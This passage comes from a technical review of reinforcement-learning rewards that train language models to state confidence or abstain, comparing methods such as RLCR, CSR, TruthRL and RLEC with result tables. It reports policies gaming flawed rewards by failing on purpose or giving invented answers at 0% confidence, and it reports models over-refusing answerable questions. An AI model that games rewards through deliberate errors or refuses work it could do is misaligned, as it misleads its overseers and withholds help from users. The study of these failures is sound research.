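RLCR meets all three, while log loss with a point for correctness meets only the first two. Tan and colleagues also give a test that needs only some calculus. The ratios f′(c)/(c − 1) and g′(c)/c must be equal and negative at every confidence level, and as c approaches zero, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one.

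The test shows how heavily a developer can weight the Brier score. With weight k, the functions are f(c) = 1 − k(1 − c)² and g(c) = −kc². Both ratios equal −2k, so the reward is proper for any positive k. At zero confidence, however, a right answer earns 1 − k and a wrong one earns 0, so k can't exceed 1 or the wrong answer would earn more.

At k = 2, an honest answer receives an average reward of 2p² − p. If it has a 30% chance of being right, that is −0.12, less than the 0 for a deliberate error. The average is negative for every honest answer with less than a 50% chance of being right. A developer who wants better calibration might raise the weight k, but RLCR's weight of 1 is already the highest that avoids this problem.

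### Whether policies exploit the flaw

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with several rewards to see whether it would learn to fail on purpose. They used two sets of mathematics problems, BigMath and DeepMath-103K, and two versions of HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from different paragraphs. In one version, they removed two paragraphs at random, sometimes including ones the answer depends on. The table shows accuracy after training.

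| Questions | Correctness only | Brier, weight 1 (RLCR) | Brier, weight 2 | Log loss plus correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath, easy | 95.4% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 93.9% |
| BigMath, hard | 32.3% | 31.2% | 31.9% | 27.5% |
| DeepMath, easy | 53.1% | 51.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepMath, hard | 41.9% | 39.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Modified HotpotQA, easy | 62.7% | 63.2% | 53.0% | 20.2% |
| Modified HotpotQA, medium | 42.5% | 41.8% | 23.2% | 6.2% |
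| Modified HotpotQA, hard | 21.0% | 20.3% | 9.6% | 2.0% |
| HotpotQA | 65.7% | 65.0% | 65.1% | 64.7% |

On modified HotpotQA, the policy gave up selectively. With a Brier weight of 2, it lost about a sixth of its correct answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, which is consistent with the 50% threshold. On DeepMath it gave up on everything, including easy questions it could otherwise have answered correctly about half the time. But on hard BigMath problems, where its chances of answering correctly were mostly well below 50%, a weight of 2 made almost no difference.

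When Tan and colleagues trained on log loss or the Brier score without any reward for correctness, accuracy fell to nearly zero on all four datasets. They leave open exactly when a policy learns to exploit a flawed reward, so a trial run on one dataset can't show that such a reward is safe.

The exploit often looked harmless in a single answer, such as "Unknown" with 0% confidence. Some users may prefer that to an answer with a 30% chance of being right. But an invented answer with 0% confidence earns the same reward as an honest "Unknown."

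Log loss can be made safe by reducing its weight to about 0.19 and keeping confidence between 1/203 and 202/203. The policy trained with this smaller weight was about as accurate as the one trained on correctness alone.

Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee good training either. Tan and colleagues' Brier-log hybrid reward meets all three, but a model trained with it scored 33.1% on easy DeepMath problems, compared with 53.1% for a model rewarded only for correctness. The conditions describe which policy would earn the most reward, but training may not find that policy.

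### Errors on the high and low side

Even an honest policy will misjudge its chances somewhat, and proper rewards differ in which mistakes cost more. The Brier-log hybrid pays c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. (This is the average, over all possible confidence targets, of the answer-or-abstain reward in the next section.) For an answer with a true 60% chance, the average losses from misstating confidence by 20 points are:

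| Reward | Loss from saying 40% | Loss from saying 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Brier, weight 1 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.038 | 0.077 |

Tan and colleagues designed Overconfidence-4 to penalize overstatement less than understatement, while the hybrid penalizes overstatement more. In their experiments, rewards more lenient toward overstatement generally produced more overconfident policies. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, which they attribute to many badly formatted answers. A developer building a medical assistant might choose the hybrid to limit overconfidence, after checking that it doesn't reduce accuracy as it did on DeepMath.

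### RLCR inside and outside its training data

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. The researchers removed none, one or both of the two paragraphs needed for the answer, so low confidence was often justified. The model wrote its reasoning and answer, then a short analysis of its uncertainty, then its confidence.

For comparison, they trained the same model with ordinary RLVR and asked it for its confidence afterwards. They also trained a classifier to predict whether each of the RLVR model's answers was right. The classifier was a 7-billion-parameter language model, so using it roughly doubles the size of the system. They tested every method on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

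| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Other datasets, accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLVR and classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The first two rows give mixed support to the argument that right-or-wrong rewards encourage overconfidence. On HotpotQA, RLVR reduced calibration error, probably because accuracy rose by 23 points, which narrowed the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy. RLVR harmed calibration on the other datasets, where the questions were unfamiliar and accuracy hardly changed, raising calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46. The model was already badly overconfident before this training began.

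RLCR cut calibration error on HotpotQA to 0.03 and lost less than one point of accuracy. But its Brier score was 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.235 that an equally accurate model would get by reporting 62% confidence on every answer. Its confidence scores were useful but modest at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.69.

On the other datasets, RLCR's ECE of 0.21 is less than half that of RLVR, but still large. If the error were all overconfidence, answers given with 80% confidence would be right only 59% of the time. The classifier's ECE was close to RLCR's, at 0.24, although its AUROC was clearly lower. A developer who already has a policy trained with RLVR could therefore get much of the improvement in ECE without retraining it, but would have to run a second large model.

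Damani and colleagues also tested whether the written analysis alone would have been enough. Asking the RLVR model for the same analysis lowered its HotpotQA error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its error from 0.03 to 0.09 but shortened its answers from 249 tokens to 113. So most of the improvement came from the reward.

With several answers to the same question, weighting each answer's vote by its stated confidence also gave higher accuracy than a plain majority vote. On unfamiliar datasets, though, the model's confidences in conflicting answers often added up to more than 100%.

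### The cost of a warm-up

In a separate experiment, Damani and colleagues trained the same model on 15,000 mathematics problems. RLCR again matched RLVR's accuracy on mathematics (72.7% against 72.9%) and reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. Here the classifier had the same ECE as RLCR and ranked answers better (AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67).

They then tried to improve the written analyses with a short round of supervised training before RLCR. The untrained model wrote solutions to 500 problems, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote analyses of how uncertain each solution was. The results on five datasets outside mathematics were:

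| Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| RLVR | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| RLCR | 50.9% | 0.25 |
| Warm-up, then RLCR | 43.8% | 0.18 |

The warm-up gave the best calibration, but accuracy was 7 points lower than with RLCR alone and lower than the untrained model's. Damani and colleagues suspect that the supervised examples made the model lose some of its knowledge. Accuracy on mathematics was still 72.2%, so a developer who tested only on mathematics would have missed the loss.

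### Other runs of RLCR

In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three models on mathematics with RLVR and RLCR as baselines for their own method. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), who include several of RLCR's inventors, used both rewards on Qwen3-8B.

| Run | Test questions | ECE, RLVR | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 0.40 | 0.22 |
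| | Other subjects | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Lee and Lee, Llama-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Mathematics | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| | Other subjects | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Puri and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Medical diagnosis | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| | HotpotQA with missing paragraphs | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| | Programming | 0.56 | 0.53 |

RLCR lowered calibration error in every row, but hardly at all in programming. Its programming answers were right only 27% of the time, so a calibration error of 0.53 means the model was still very overconfident.

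Lee and Lee also found a larger loss of accuracy than Damani and colleagues did. On mathematics, RLCR scored 2 points below RLVR with Qwen2.5-7B and 7 points below with the distilled Llama model. The proof that calibration does not reduce accuracy applies to the best possible policy, and these policies may have fallen short of it.

Puri and colleagues extended RLCR to three answers per question, each with its own confidence. For a patient with a fever who was coughing up blood, one model assigned 40% to tuberculosis, 30% to pneumonia and 30% to bronchitis. In programming, this version reduced the calibration error of the top answer to 0.37. But on HotpotQA it raised the error from 0.13 to 0.31, because the model tended to make its three confidences add up to 100%. The right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time, so the total should usually have been much lower.

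### The same answer with different numbers

In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (posted May 2026), Yu, Niu and colleagues object to relying on a model's stated confidence at all. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with RLCR and found that it could give different confidences for answers with the same meaning. Even for a single answer, it often assigned substantial probability to several different confidence numbers. A user might therefore see 60% or 90% for the same answer, depending on chance or wording.

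Damani and colleagues had reported more reassuring results for their own model. When they fixed an answer and had the model repeat the uncertainty analysis, its confidence estimates usually stayed close together, and averaging them improved calibration only modestly. The two studies tested different models, and Yu and colleagues also varied the wording of the answer.

Their alternative is to measure how often the policy gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. They use semantic entropy, a measure that Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in 2023. The policy answers the question several times, and a judge model groups the answers by meaning. If P is the share of answers in each group, then

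semantic entropy = −Σ P × ln(P)

confidence = e^(−semantic entropy)

Suppose the policy answers the bridge question 16 times. If every answer says 1932, the entropy is 0 and the confidence is 100%. If 12 say 1932 and 4 say 1934, the entropy is 0.56 and the confidence is 57%. If the answers split evenly among four dates, the confidence is 25%. Answers that differ only in wording, such as "1932" and "It opened in 1932", count as the same answer.

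Agreement among answers is a poor guide to correctness if the policy keeps repeating the same mistake, and RLVR doesn't discourage this because every wrong answer gets a reward of 0. Yu and colleagues therefore add a reward based on agreement, in a method they call calibration with semantic reward (CSR). A right answer gets the usual point plus the share of other answers in its GRPO group that agree with it, while a wrong answer gets the share that disagree with it.

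For example, suppose that in a group of eight, three answers give the right date, 1932, four say 1934 and one says 1928. With equal weight on the two parts of the reward, the results are:

| Answer | For being right | For agreement or disagreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 (three answers) | 1 | 2/7 = 0.29 | 1.29 |
| 1934 (four answers) | 0 | 4/7 = 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1928 (one answer) | 0 | 7/7 = 1.00 | 1.00 |

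The group average is 0.89, so training makes 1934 less likely but makes 1928 slightly more likely. This spreads out the wrong answers and makes agreement a better sign of correctness, but each wrong answer is still wrong. The reward may also discourage abstention. If the judge groups all "I don't know" replies together and marks them wrong, they lose reward for agreeing with one another.

The weight on agreement matters for the same reason as the weight on the Brier score. Yu and colleagues raise it from 0.8 to 1.2 during training. At 1.2, an answer that no other answer matches earns 1 if it is right and 1.2 if it is wrong. They expect right answers to be common by that stage, but accuracy on HotpotQA ended at only 24% to 30%, so in some groups wrong answers probably still earned more than right ones. When they trained on the agreement reward alone, accuracy fell to about 3%.

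They trained three models on 10,000 HotpotQA questions without the supporting paragraphs, then tested them on HotpotQA and three other sets of short-answer questions. These are averages over the four datasets:

| Model | ECE: RLVR | RLCR | CSR | AUROC: RLVR | RLCR | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
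| Mistral-7B | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

CSR did best on both measures for all three models, and its average accuracy was within 2 points of RLVR's. But the comparison with RLCR is uneven, because RLCR's confidence was a number stated once, while CSR's came from 16 samples. RLVR's confidence also came from 16 samples, so comparing CSR with RLVR gives a better idea of what the new reward added.

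Sampling alone accounts for part of the benefit. When confidence was based on agreement among its sampled answers, the untrained Llama model had an ECE of 0.17, about the same as RLCR's 0.16, and a higher AUROC. A developer could therefore try sampling before training anything.

Generating the 16 answers took little compute because they were short. On Qwen, they took 199 tokens in total, including the prompts, compared with 641 for one RLCR answer with its reasoning and analysis. The judge takes more compute because it has to make up to 120 comparisons per question to group the answers. Replacing the judge with a simple measure of word overlap changed the average ECE by less than 0.01, but this measure worked poorly on answers written as full sentences. Yu and colleagues didn't test long answers, which would be harder to group by meaning.

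### Confidence in the reasoning

*RL-ARC*, posted in October 2026, keeps the stated number but asks for another one beside it. The policy gives its confidence that its reasoning is sound as well as its confidence in the answer. The reward starts from RLCR's and makes a further deduction:

- If the answer is right, subtract 0.4 × (answer confidence − reasoning confidence)².
- If the answer is wrong, subtract 0.15 × (reasoning confidence)².

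Suppose the policy assigns 90% confidence to its answer and 60% to its reasoning. A right answer earns 0.99 − 0.036 = 0.954, and a wrong one earns −0.81 − 0.054 = −0.864. The aim is for a policy that detects a weak step in its reasoning to lower its confidence in the answer too. However, the reward depends on whether the final answer is right, not on whether the reasoning is.

The extra terms also make the reward no longer exactly proper. If an answer has a true 60% chance of being right, the policy earns the most reward by stating about 57% confidence in the answer and 46% in the reasoning. This slight push toward understatement may help on unfamiliar questions, where policies tend to be overconfident.

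With Qwen2.5-7B, *RL-ARC* lowered ECE outside mathematics from 0.20 with RLCR to 0.16, and recovered most of the accuracy that RLCR had lost. But both methods had an AUROC of 0.54, barely above chance. Lee and Lee also shuffled the model's confidences at random among its answers. The shuffled confidences contained no information about individual answers, yet the ECE was still only 0.19, compared with 0.50 for RLVR. Nearly all of the improvement over RLVR could therefore come from the model being less confident overall.

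The results were better with Qwen3-8B, a stronger model. Outside mathematics, *RL-ARC* lowered the model's ECE from 0.22 to 0.17 and raised its AUROC from 0.66 to 0.69. On mathematics, AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.83. This suggests that the stronger model can judge its own reasoning more usefully, but the method still depends on stated confidence, so the objection that these numbers can vary for the same answer still applies.

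### A probability for each sentence

A single confidence score is of little use for a long answer. If one sentence in a ten-sentence biography is doubtful, the reader needs to know which one. Tan and colleagues describe a method by Zhang and colleagues (2026) in which the policy adds a confidence score to every sentence. A judge decides whether each sentence is factually correct, and the reward scores that sentence's confidence with log loss. There is no separate reward for accuracy.

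The method's weakness follows from the earlier arithmetic. A true sentence earns ln(q) and a false one ln(1 − q), so no sentence can earn more than 0. Suppose an answer about the Alder Street bridge contains these three sentences:

| Sentence | Confidence | Correct? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge crosses a river. | 100% | Yes | 0 |
| It opened in 1932. | 95% | Yes | −0.05 |
| It cost $90,000 to build. | 60% | No | −0.92 |

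Deleting the last sentence raises the total from −0.97 to −0.05. That deletion would be reasonable, but the policy would also gain on average by deleting a doubtful sentence that had a good chance of being true. A deliberately false sentence with 0% confidence would receive a reward of 0, the same as the true sentence about the river that was stated with certainty.

Using RLCR's reward for each sentence would remove the benefit of deliberate errors, since a sentence with probability p of being true would earn p² on average if its stated confidence were honest. But the developer would still have to decide how to combine the rewards. Adding them would encourage the policy to keep writing, because even a sentence with a 10% chance of being true raises the expected total by 0.01. If they are averaged instead, a 60% sentence lowers the score of an answer whose other sentences are 95% certain,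 which would encourage the policy to omit it even when the reader would want to know it. As with rewards for supported claims, the developer would need separate terms for detail and relevance.

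## Rewarding abstention when confidence is too low

A policy that states its confidence still answers every question, and the reader must decide whether to trust an answer given with 40% confidence. The policy can instead output "I don't know" when its chance of being right is too low. The threshold depends on the rewards for right answers, errors and abstentions.

### How payoffs set the threshold

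Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and an error costs L. If the policy has a probability q of being right, answering earns on average

q − L × (1 − q)

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer loses L points, and abstaining scores 0. If an answer has probability q of being correct, its expected score is q − L(1 − q), which is greater than 0 when q is greater than L/(1 + L). To set a confidence target of p, the developer uses a penalty of L = p/(1 − p).

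For a target of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6, so the policy should abstain, while one with an 80% chance has an expected reward of 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2, so the policy should give it. The penalty rises with the target, from 1 at 50% to 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%.

A policy that follows this rule perfectly will meet the target, because every answer it gives has at least a 75% chance of being right. But a policy that overestimates its chances may miss the target.

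With other reward values, the threshold is the reward for abstaining minus the reward for an error, divided by the reward for a right answer minus the reward for an error. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gives 2 for a right answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for an error, so the threshold is (1 + 1)/(2 + 1), or two thirds. It also gives a bonus of up to 1 point for the share of facts in the policy's reasoning that a knowledge base supports, which can change the threshold. For example, if the reasoning before an answer contains only supported facts and the reasoning before a refusal contains none, only the answer gets the extra point, and the threshold falls to one third.

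### Training with one fixed penalty

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used the simplest version, with 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, which implies a threshold of 50%. They trained with GRPO on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions. These are the results on CRAG for Llama-3.1-8B with retrieved documents:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
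| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The right-or-wrong reward nearly eliminated abstention, as Kalai and colleagues' account of guessing predicts. TruthRL halved the errors and reduced correct answers by less than 4 percentage points. Averaged over CRAG and three datasets not used in training, it reduced correct answers by 8 points and errors by 29 points.

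Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, which moves the threshold.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 68% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 76% |

The policy abstained more as the threshold rose. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining, but they measure success as right answers minus wrong ones, which is the same formula as the reward with 0 for abstaining. If an abstention is worth half a point to the user, the policy in the last row scores 51.6 and the one in the middle row 49.2.

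*KnowRL* shows that a model can abstain more often without getting better at choosing when to abstain. Ren and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and tested it on 300 questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. Errors fell from 78.0% to 57.7% and refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%, but the number of correct answers stayed at five. With a confidence threshold of two thirds, the trained model should have refused nearly everything, yet it answered 59% of the questions and got about 3% of those right.

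When Ren and colleagues repeated the experiment with five sampled answers per question, they also tested Skywork-OR1-7B, another reasoning model, on a Chinese version of SimpleQA. Refusals rose from 35% to 68%, but the accuracy of the remaining answers went from 11.0% to 10.3%, about what refusing questions at random would have produced. The share of all questions answered correctly fell from 7.1% to 3.3%.

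The scores given to answers and refusals seem to account for most of the change on SimpleQA. Without the reward for supported facts, the DeepSeek model made errors on 60.7% of the questions and refused 37.3%, close to the full method's results. When refusals earned −1, the same as errors, the threshold was 0 and the trained model refused about as often as it had before training.

### One model for each penalty

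Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) present Reinforced Hesitation in *Honesty over Accuracy*. They train a separate model for each penalty, so a user who needs fewer errors can choose a stricter model. They first used Qwen3-1.7B and Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which the solver works out who always tells the truth and who always lies.

- With no penalty, the model almost never abstained, and about 15% of its answers were wrong.
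- With a penalty of 1, 2 or 5, errors fell below 2%. The models abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones.
- With a penalty of 10, errors fell below 1%.
- With a penalty of 20, the model abstained on every puzzle.

The run with a penalty of 10 nearly ended the same way. After about 80 training steps, the model was abstaining on 97% of the easy puzzles, but by step 300 this had fallen to 10%, while abstention on the hard puzzles stayed above 95%. Stopping the run at step 80 would have made the penalty seem too high.

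### Refusing too much

A penalty of 20 implies a threshold of about 95%, and the model could presumably solve some of the easy puzzles that reliably. But a policy that always abstains can't recover on its own, because every response in a group earns 0 and training has no signal to make it answer again.

A faulty verifier can make a model abstain too often even when the penalty for wrong answers is modest. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language model judge with a simple rule-based check, the model trained with TruthRL got no questions right and 3.6% wrong, so it must have abstained on the other 96.4%. They attribute the difference to the judge's better recognition of partly correct answers. Suppose an answer is right 80% of the time, but the rule recognizes only half of the right answers because the wording differs. Training then rewards the answer only 40% of the time, which is below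 the 50% threshold for answering.

Supervised training on refusals has a similar problem outside its training data. In R-Tuning, a method from 2024, the developer finds questions the model can't answer and trains it to reply "I don't know" to them. Wei and colleagues applied R-Tuning to Llama-3.1-8B using factual questions, then tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model solved 83% of the problems before R-Tuning, but afterwards it solved 2% and abstained on 91%. When trained with TruthRL instead, it solved 85% and abstained on 3%.

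An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, measured how training affects abstention on questions a model could already answer. They divided the test questions into those the model answered correctly before training and those it didn't, and counted an abstention on the first group as a mistake. They trained Llama-3-8B on one set of factual questions and tested it on others. R-Tuning cut the share answered correctly from 68% to 26% on TriviaQA and from 65% to 15% on SciQ.

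Their own method, FiSCoRe, has the policy label each answer "sure" or "unsure". The policy earns a reward for "sure" if at least five of ten sampled answers agree in meaning, or for "unsure" if fewer do. Correct answers earn a separate reward. FiSCoRe kept far more of the right answers, at 62% on TriviaQA and 52% on SciQ. However, R-Tuning did better on the combined measure of helpfulness and appropriate abstention on the dataset used for training, so testing on that dataset alone would have favored the method that generalized worse.

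### A target in the prompt

With a fixed penalty for wrong answers, a user who wants a different confidence threshold needs a different model. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold and the penalty in the prompt, so that one model can serve users with different thresholds.

Telling an existing model to abstain when its confidence is low doesn't seem to be enough. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models of 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and still gave wrong answers more than 10% of the time. With a 100-point penalty, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident, so abstaining would have scored higher on many of these questions.

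In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to train models to abstain when their confidence is too low, with a method they call Explicit Risk Thresholding (ERT). For each training problem, they chose a random confidence target p between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt, and penalized wrong answers by p/(1 − p). They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems with GRPO.

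The model abstained about equally often at every target. It abstained even at a target of 0, where wrong guesses aren't penalized, so it often solved fewer problems than a model trained on right-or-wrong rewards. Wu and colleagues suggest that random targets made the training signal too noisy, and they then had the model state its confidence instead.

Mohamadi and colleagues had slightly more success with a single model trained on mathematics with penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. Its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points as the penalty in the prompt increased from 0 to 10, compared with 34 points for separately trained models.

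### How GRPO loses the penalty

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., October 2026) offers a more specific explanation for ERT's failure. GRPO can erase the size of the penalty when it divides by the group's standard deviation.

Suppose a group contains four errors and four abstentions. At a target of 50%, each error receives a reward of −1 and each abstention receives 0. The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the errors get an advantage of −1 and the abstentions +1. At a target of 90%, each error receives −9, the mean is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5. The advantages are still −1 and +1, so the update is no stronger even though the penalty is nine times as large.

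The same happens in any group with only two different rewards, such as four right answers and four errors. The advantages depend on the target only when a group contains right answers, errors and abstentions. With four right answers, two errors and two abstentions, each abstention gets an advantage of −0.30 at a target of 50% and +0.42 at 90%, so the policy learns to abstain less at the lower target and more at the higher one.

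Such groups were rare in ERT's training and became rarer, while groups in which every answer earned the same reward eventually dominated. Doubling the group size from 8 to 16 roughly doubled the compute needed to generate the answers, but the ERT model still behaved much the same at every target.

### The repair in RLEC

He and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with explicit confidence targets (RLEC). It makes three changes.

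1. **Drop the division.** Advantages are now the reward minus the group mean, so a larger penalty produces a larger update. But at a target of 99%, errors and abstentions in the group of eight would get advantages of −49.5 and +49.5, and a few such groups could drown out all the others.
2. **Bound the penalty.** Multiplying every reward by 1 − p gives 1 − p for a right answer, −p for an error and 0 for an abstention. This never costs more than 1 point, and it leaves the threshold at p because it scales all three payoffs by the same amount.
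3. **Change the scaling during training.** The full reduction makes the signal too weak to learn from, so the multiplier is (1 − p)^b, where b rises steadily from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end.

The table shows the advantage of each abstention in the group of four errors and four abstentions. Each error gets the negative of that advantage.

| Target | GRPO | No division, b = 0 | No division, b = 1 |
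|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 4.50 | 0.45 |

With b = 1, right answers earn 1 point more than errors, whatever the target. A group containing only right answers and errors therefore provides no information about the target, even without the division.

He and colleagues tested these changes separately. When they restored the division, the model again abstained about equally at every target, which supports their explanation. But it also abstained about equally without the division when b stayed at 1, so dropping the division was necessary but not sufficient for the model to distinguish the targets. With b fixed at 0, the model learned to distinguish them early, but its abstention rate fluctuated sharply.

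The case for changing b during training is weaker. With b fixed at 0.5, the model took about 400 steps to separate the targets, but by the end it followed them slightly better than RLEC did on both measures. He and colleagues chose the changing version because it separated the targets earlier and was more accurate when it had to answer every question (46.6% against 45.8%). They ran each setting only once, so differences this small could be due to chance.

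### How well RLEC meets the target

He and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, on mathematics problems and on HotpotQA questions with some of the relevant paragraphs removed. They then tested the models on eight benchmarks at targets from 0 to 90%.

As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the 4B model trained with RLEC increased its average abstention rate from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy among its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. Both figures hardly changed for models trained with ERT, TruthRL or right-or-wrong rewards. When the target was 0, the RLEC model answered 46.6% of questions correctly, nearly as many as the 47.1% for the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards.

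The 4B model clearly responds to the target, but its average accuracy of 81% is still 9 points below the 90% target. Results also differ widely between benchmarks. In the table below, the shortfall is how many percentage points accuracy fell below the target, averaged over the ten targets, with any target the model exceeded counted as 0. The score is the average of the bounded rewards, so a model that always abstained would score 0.

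| Benchmark | Shortfall, 4B | Shortfall, 30B | Score, 4B | Score, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| MATH-500 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.0 | 0.0 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| HotpotQA | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| MMLU-Pro (science subjects) | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 15.7 | 7.2 | −0.02 | 0.11 |
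| AA-Omniscience (factual recall) | 25.9 | 20.9 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| SimpleQA-Verified (factual recall) | 38.1 | 36.8 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

The models nearly always met the target on HotpotQA and most of the mathematics, which resemble the training data. They missed it on factual recall questions. On SimpleQA-Verified, the 4B model's shortfall implies that only about 8% of its answers were right, averaged over the targets above 0. The model trained on right-or-wrong rewards had almost the same shortfall, 38.9 points. Both RLEC models would have scored higher on the two factual recall benchmarks by answering "I don't know" to every question.

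Better detection of missing knowledge would help most on these questions. The policy may have failed because it was trained to recognize difficult mathematics and missing paragraphs but not gaps in its own memory. A developer who wants a model to abstain on factual questions should therefore include them in training and check the target on them separately.

He and colleagues also compared RLEC with RLCR, using a simple program that withheld RLCR's answer whenever its stated confidence was below the target. This is a natural comparison, because the score averaged over all targets from 0 to 100% equals half of RLCR's reward. Averaged over the benchmarks, the results were:

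| Model | Shortfall, RLCR | Shortfall, RLEC | Score, RLCR | Score, RLEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 15.6 | 11.4 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| 30B | 9.2 | 8.3 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

At 4B, RLCR's shortfall was exactly 9.0 points on four benchmarks. A model would get this figure if it met every other target and answered no questions at the 90% target, because the measure then counts its accuracy as zero. Part of RLCR's disadvantage may therefore come from abstaining rather than from errors. At 30B, the two methods made similar numbers of errors when they answered the same share of questions, but RLEC could abstain more often when the target was high.

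RLEC also allows finer control over abstention. RLCR's confidences were always multiples of 10%, so a target of 75% had the same effect as one of 80%. On problems from AIME 2024 and 2025, RLEC's abstention rate rose fairly smoothly as He and colleagues raised the target one percentage point at a time. The rate kept rising up to a target of 95%, although the targets used in training stopped at 90%.

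### Errors avoided and right answers withheld

Suppose a policy has a 60% chance of being right on each of a hundred questions, and the confidence target is 75%. It abstains on all of them, which avoids 40 errors but withholds 60 right answers. Under the formula, abstaining scores 60 points higher than answering, because a right answer earns 1 point and an error loses 3. But a user who can check an answer in seconds would be better off if the policy had answered.

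Mohamadi and colleagues' results on difficult mathematics problems show how the price rises. They trained Qwen3.5-4B with several penalties:

| Penalty | Right | Wrong | Right answers lost per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | – |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 0.2 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 7 |

The last column compares each row with the one above it. The first step avoided five errors for each right answer lost. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 made sense only for someone who thinks an error does at least seven times as much harm as a right answer does good. That may be true for a drug dose but is unlikely for homework help.

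The main argument for abstention is that readers often can't tell when a fluent answer is wrong, while "I don't know" prompts them to look elsewhere. An automated system can also pass the question to another model after an abstention. Mohamadi and colleagues tried this by asking the strictest model first and moving to a more lenient one each time. With all five models, the system solved 90.0% of the mathematics problems with an average of 1.6 queries. But the last model never abstains, so the error rate rose to 10.0%, close to the 11.4% of that model alone. Stopping before the last model gave 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, almost the same as using only the model with a penalty of 1.

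The main argument against abstention is that it discards information. An answer such as "1932, 60% confident" gives the reader a date to check, which "I don't know" does not. Stated confidence also lets readers apply their own thresholds after seeing the answer, whereas a threshold in the prompt has to be chosen beforehand. This argument depends on the stated confidence being accurate and on readers paying attention to it.

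Wu and colleagues provide a test for excessive refusal that works with any target. The developer collects the questions the model abstained on, asks them again with a target of 0 so that the model has to answer, and measures the percentage of answers that are right. If the original target was 75%, that percentage should be below 75%. If it is 85%, the model was withholding answers that were good enough to give.

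## Giving the reward model evidence to judge with

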